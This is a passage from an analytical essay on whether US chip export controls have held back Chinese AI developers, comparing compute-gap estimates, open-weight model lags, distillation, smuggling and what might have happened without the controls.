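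The main weakness of this view is that it separates serving from training too sharply, because reinforcement learning competes with serving for the same chips. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and improved it mainly with substantially more reinforcement learning. When progress comes from reinforcement learning, a company that uses its chips to serve customers has less capacity to improve its models.

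DeepSeek does not fit the pattern either. Liang said the company sized its models to what its chips could train and expected customer demand to eventually limit its income. A shortage of serving chips in China also does not stop open-weight models from spreading. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that these models can run on American cloud infrastructure.

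### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers stronger

Critics argue that the controls achieved the opposite of what Washington wanted. John Villasenor made this case in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published days after R1's release. He argued that "scarcity fosters innovation", since engineers who can always get more chips have little reason to use them carefully, while engineers in China had to find more efficient methods. He expected China to make leading chips of its own eventually, which would give it both the hardware and the better methods.

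Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, is more cautious in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). It writes that scarcity "likely" encouraged many of the methods that Chinese developers have published, and that the controls correlate with faster production of Chinese chips. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, stresses the cost to American companies of losing the Chinese market and calls the policy largely a failure "since day one".

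Jensen Huang's argument is mainly about chipmakers. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies believe that tighter controls would speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. He has also said that "China is right behind us". Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, reply that Chinese hardware is improving but the country's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. Huang's two claims are also hard to reconcile, because a country that was nearly level in chips would not stay dependent on Nvidia for long. He has a commercial interest in selling to China.

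The claim that the controls led to more efficient methods is plausible but hard to prove. DeepSeek's engineers were working on efficiency before the controls existed, although the controls probably made that work more urgent. Nobody knows how many of V3's methods would have been developed without the controls, perhaps a year later or by an American laboratory that did not publish them.

Feith answers the claim about chipmakers by noting that China built strong positions in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries, electric cars, ships, drones and telecoms without comparable American export controls, so it evidently does not need controls to motivate it. He argues that selling China more chips and equipment would "subsidize" its efforts to replace American technology.

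Huang's argument still has some force, because the ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it might never have won in open competition, even though the equipment controls limit how many it can supply. AI Frontiers argues that without American pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 and could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit its best ways of increasing production. The chip ban may well have helped Chinese chipmakers, but the controls as a whole have so far held them back.

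### Leaks, money, talent and distillation

Other analysts think the controls mattered less because so much got past them, or because something else held Chinese developers back. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) call hardware controls futile and present evidence of how leading Chinese laboratories evaded them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the milder claim that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

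Chinese developers have gained access to many restricted chips through smuggling and rental. If those chips kept Chinese models close to American ones, then compute mattered a great deal and the controls failed to block it. Getting around the controls also takes extra money and time. An expert interviewed by The Cipher Brief argues that even at the current level of smuggling, the controls impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI, and the black-market price of H200s supports this claim.

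Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution emphasises money and people as well as chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* of November 2026, he puts the American lead at six to nine months. He says American companies earn far more revenue and use it to attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including Chinese ones. These engineers also come because they get much more compute, he adds. Part of the talent gap may therefore result from the chip gap.

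Revenue can also matter for technical reasons. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead through reinforcement learning on feedback from their own users. A company sees less of that feedback when its customers run its models on other people's servers. More chips would help it keep those customers, but it would also have to win them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Interconnects sees the long-term contest as more about economics than ability.

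Distillation became the most prominent explanation after Kimi K3. The title of Fedasiuk (2026), *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expresses the idea that American companies pay for the research and the failed experiments, and Chinese companies train on the results. Distillation would help explain how a company with few chips could stay close to the leaders. But it cannot replace pretraining, and K3's critics have published no measure of how much of the model's ability came from American models.

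These explanations also overlap in time. In his newsletter of 29 November 2026, Michael Parekh describes smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as three supports for Chinese AI that all came under attack that month. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months.

### How large the compute gap is

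Estimates of the gap differ mostly because they measure different things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio for total capacity.

If Washington takes a looser approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, Rhodium Group expects the United States to have seven times as much computing power installed in 2027 as Chinese companies can use in total. If Washington instead blocks remote access, smuggling and H200 sales effectively, it expects the United States to have 12 times as much. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have about 40% less computing power under strict enforcement.

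The gap between individual sites is wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's main AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia. The centre is one of the largest in China but has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The size of a single site matters most for pretraining.

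| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source and date |
|---|---:|---|
| Computing power delivered to each country since 2022 | about 7 times | Bogaart and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Computing power in the United States and all that Chinese companies can use, in 2027 | 7 to 12 times | Rhodium Group, December 2026 |
| Investment by cloud companies in AI data centres | 7 times | McGuire, December 2025 |
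| Colossus 2 and Huawei's main AI data centre | about 14 times | Cottier and Bye, November 2026 |
| A leading American developer and DeepSeek | 20 times | Liang, May 2026, unconfirmed |
| American compute and "ours" | 10 to 100 times | Lin, January 2026 |

The company estimates are higher because many companies share China's computing power. The 20,000 H100-equivalents that Liang described for DeepSeek are 0.4% of the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress counted for Chinese companies in October 2026, as ServerNews reported. The two figures are five months apart, and Liang may have left out rented chips. But another 0.4% of the national total would double DeepSeek's stock, so its shortage depends on how chips are divided among Chinese companies as well as on how many there are.

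The similar ratios for spending and computing power fit two opposite explanations. McGuire says Chinese cloud companies invest less mainly because they cannot get enough chips to fill large data centres. Money could instead be the tighter limit, with the companies having a seventh of the computing power because they spend a seventh as much. Alibaba's spending plans and Chinese black-market prices support McGuire's explanation for the largest companies. Z.ai's accounts from before its listing support the second explanation for a start-up.

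### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had at least the same score to the day the developer published the open model's weights. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed for comparisons over time.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. Neither figure includes any time when American companies had equally good models that they had not released.

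A lag in months can hide the size of the difference in ability. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, and 14 ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka's method converts both differences to about three months because the best closed models improved slowly during the summer and quickly in the autumn.

| Measure | Lag | Open-weight models and date |
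|---|---:|---|
| General ability, Raschka | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 |
| General ability, Epoch AI | 4 months on average | Best open-weight models since January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, UK AI Security Institute | about 5 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 |

Epoch AI calculated the four-month average using its own index of general ability. The longer figure for cybersecurity comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It differs from Raschka's result partly because of the choice of model. The best open-weight model in Barry's analysis was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

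The kind of task seems to matter more. On 8 December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which compared the two models on three simulated computer networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so the Chinese model was about five months behind in hacking at release, compared with two months in general ability. AISI notes that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in long hacking tasks in the spring, which gave open-weight developers more to catch up with.

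Maier reports that Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Some of the lag in cybersecurity may therefore reflect caution rather than a lack of chips. Moonshot's caution cannot explain Barry's figure, which is for a different company's model.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, either deliberately or by accident. The post does not cover models from late 2026, so the difference may have changed since.

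### Whether the lag tracks compute

A rough calculation shows how far behind a company with fewer chips ought to be. Suppose that all developers improve their methods at the same speed and that their computing power grows at the same rate. A follower then reaches the leader's present level once its effective compute, meaning the computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, has grown by as much as the gap:

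expected lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth of effective compute)

Amodei estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If developers' computing power grows at that rate too, then combined with the falling cost, their effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that pace, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 10 months behind, and one with a twentieth about 16 months.

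The lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measured in general ability are much shorter. One reason could be that Chinese developers put a larger share of their compute into the models they release, so the compute gap between training runs is smaller than the gap between companies. Followers also need fewer experiments because they can see which ideas worked for the leader. Distillation would shorten the lag further. But the lag of eight to ten months on secret benchmarks is close to what would be expected from a sevenfold gap in compute, so the short lags do not disprove the view that compute is the main limit.

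The history of the lag suggests that methods can matter more than compute over short periods. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap in its data. R1, released less than a month later, was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, exactly 130 days before R1. The training that produced R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training.

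The size of that drop is uncertain because the two figures come from different indices. On SemiAnalysis's composite of four tests, V3 was almost level with GPT-4o, released only seven months earlier. The direction of the change is more certain, since the gap was also smallest around R1 in the LessWrong post.

After that, the measures disagree about whether the lag shrank. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it fell to between 2 and 3.5 months as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax released stronger models. Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months, slightly longer than the three months it reported earlier. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. There is no reliable record of each developer's chips to compare these changes with.

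### Whether efficiency can replace scale

Suppose an American company has 20 units of compute and a Chinese company has one. The Chinese company invents a method that gets three times as much out of each chip. Its effective compute rises to three units, and the gap falls from 20 times to less than seven. If the Chinese company publishes the method and the American company adopts it, the American company has 60 effective units and the gap is 20 times again.

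Open-weight developers are especially likely to have their methods copied, because many of them describe those methods in papers and anyone can study the models. Their American rivals publish much less. An efficient method therefore gives a Chinese developer an advantage only until competitors copy it. The main problem with Villasenor's argument is that, although scarcity may produce better methods, the companies with the most chips can gain the most from them.

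Leading American companies do not always gain from methods that Chinese developers publish. They may already have an equivalent method. Some of DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow links is of little use to a company with Nvidia's newest racks, and some methods that help small models do not help very large ones.

Efficiency can fully replace scale when the goal is fixed. A factory that needs a model to inspect parts gains nothing from a larger one once inspections are reliable. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers see AI mainly as a tool for manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress because of both their constraints and Beijing's priorities. A three-month lag may hardly matter for those purposes.

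A developer that wants to match the best models has to keep up as they improve, and efficiency can only help so much. V4-Flash's longer answers made up for its smaller size on reasoning tasks but not on knowledge tasks.

### What would have happened without the controls

Every estimate of the controls' effect depends on assumptions about how developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would have fared with free access to Nvidia's chips since 2022. Without the controls, Beijing might still have protected its chipmakers, start-ups might still have lacked money, and while supplies were short, every chip sold to China would have left one fewer for other buyers.

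According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. As a rough estimate, if China had received that share of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and all other countries' shares had shrunk in proportion, the United States would have ended up with 60% to 64%. That is about 2.4 to 3.2 times China's share, instead of seven times.

This estimate probably overstates what the controls took away. Nvidia's revenue also included graphics cards for games, and China's share might have fallen even without the controls, because American companies increased their spending on AI enormously after 2022. The estimate also ignores chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It still suggests that the controls could account for a large part of the national gap, and that the United States would have been ahead without them.

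The effect on models is harder to estimate. By the formula above, reducing the gap from seven times to three would shorten the lag by more than four months. That is longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's entire lag at release, but it does not mean Moonshot would otherwise have overtaken Anthropic, because much of a follower's progress comes from copying what has already worked, which stops helping once it has caught up. The formula also does not account for which companies would have received the extra chips.

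### Open-weight developers outside China

Developers elsewhere do not face these controls, so they offer a partial comparison. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December 2026, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips and also designs its own, so unrestricted access to chips is not enough to produce the best open-weight model.

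The two models also need similar amounts of computation per token. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, while K3 uses at least 56 billion if its experts are equal in size. A company that could have trained a much larger model chose not to, or at least did not publish it.

An earlier case also shows that a developer with plenty of chips can get less out of them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. On SemiAnalysis's composite, Llama scored 86 and V3 94.1. The comparison is not quite fair to Meta, because V3 came out five months later and had a more efficient design.

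Chinese developers might still gain from more chips. Amazon and Meta differ from Moonshot in their staff, their aims and how much they depend on open-weight models. The American companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed, and Moonshot is behind those models. Comparing only open-weight models therefore leaves out the best evidence of what unrestricted computing power can do.

The controls may also affect which companies publish their weights. A developer without enough chips to serve all its users has a reason to let others run its model, while a company with enough chips can keep the model and the revenue to itself. If the shortage has encouraged Chinese companies to publish their best models, their lead in open-weight models is partly a result of the controls.

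A better comparison would be with a start-up outside China that had Moonshot's budget, similar researchers, the same access to American models' outputs and as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. None of the leading open-weight models in Raschka's comparison comes from such a company. Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer had unrestricted access to chips, was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, only a week more than K3.1 Pro in November 2026. But the two models come from different years and very different companies, so comparing them cannot show how much either developer gained or lost from its supply of chips.
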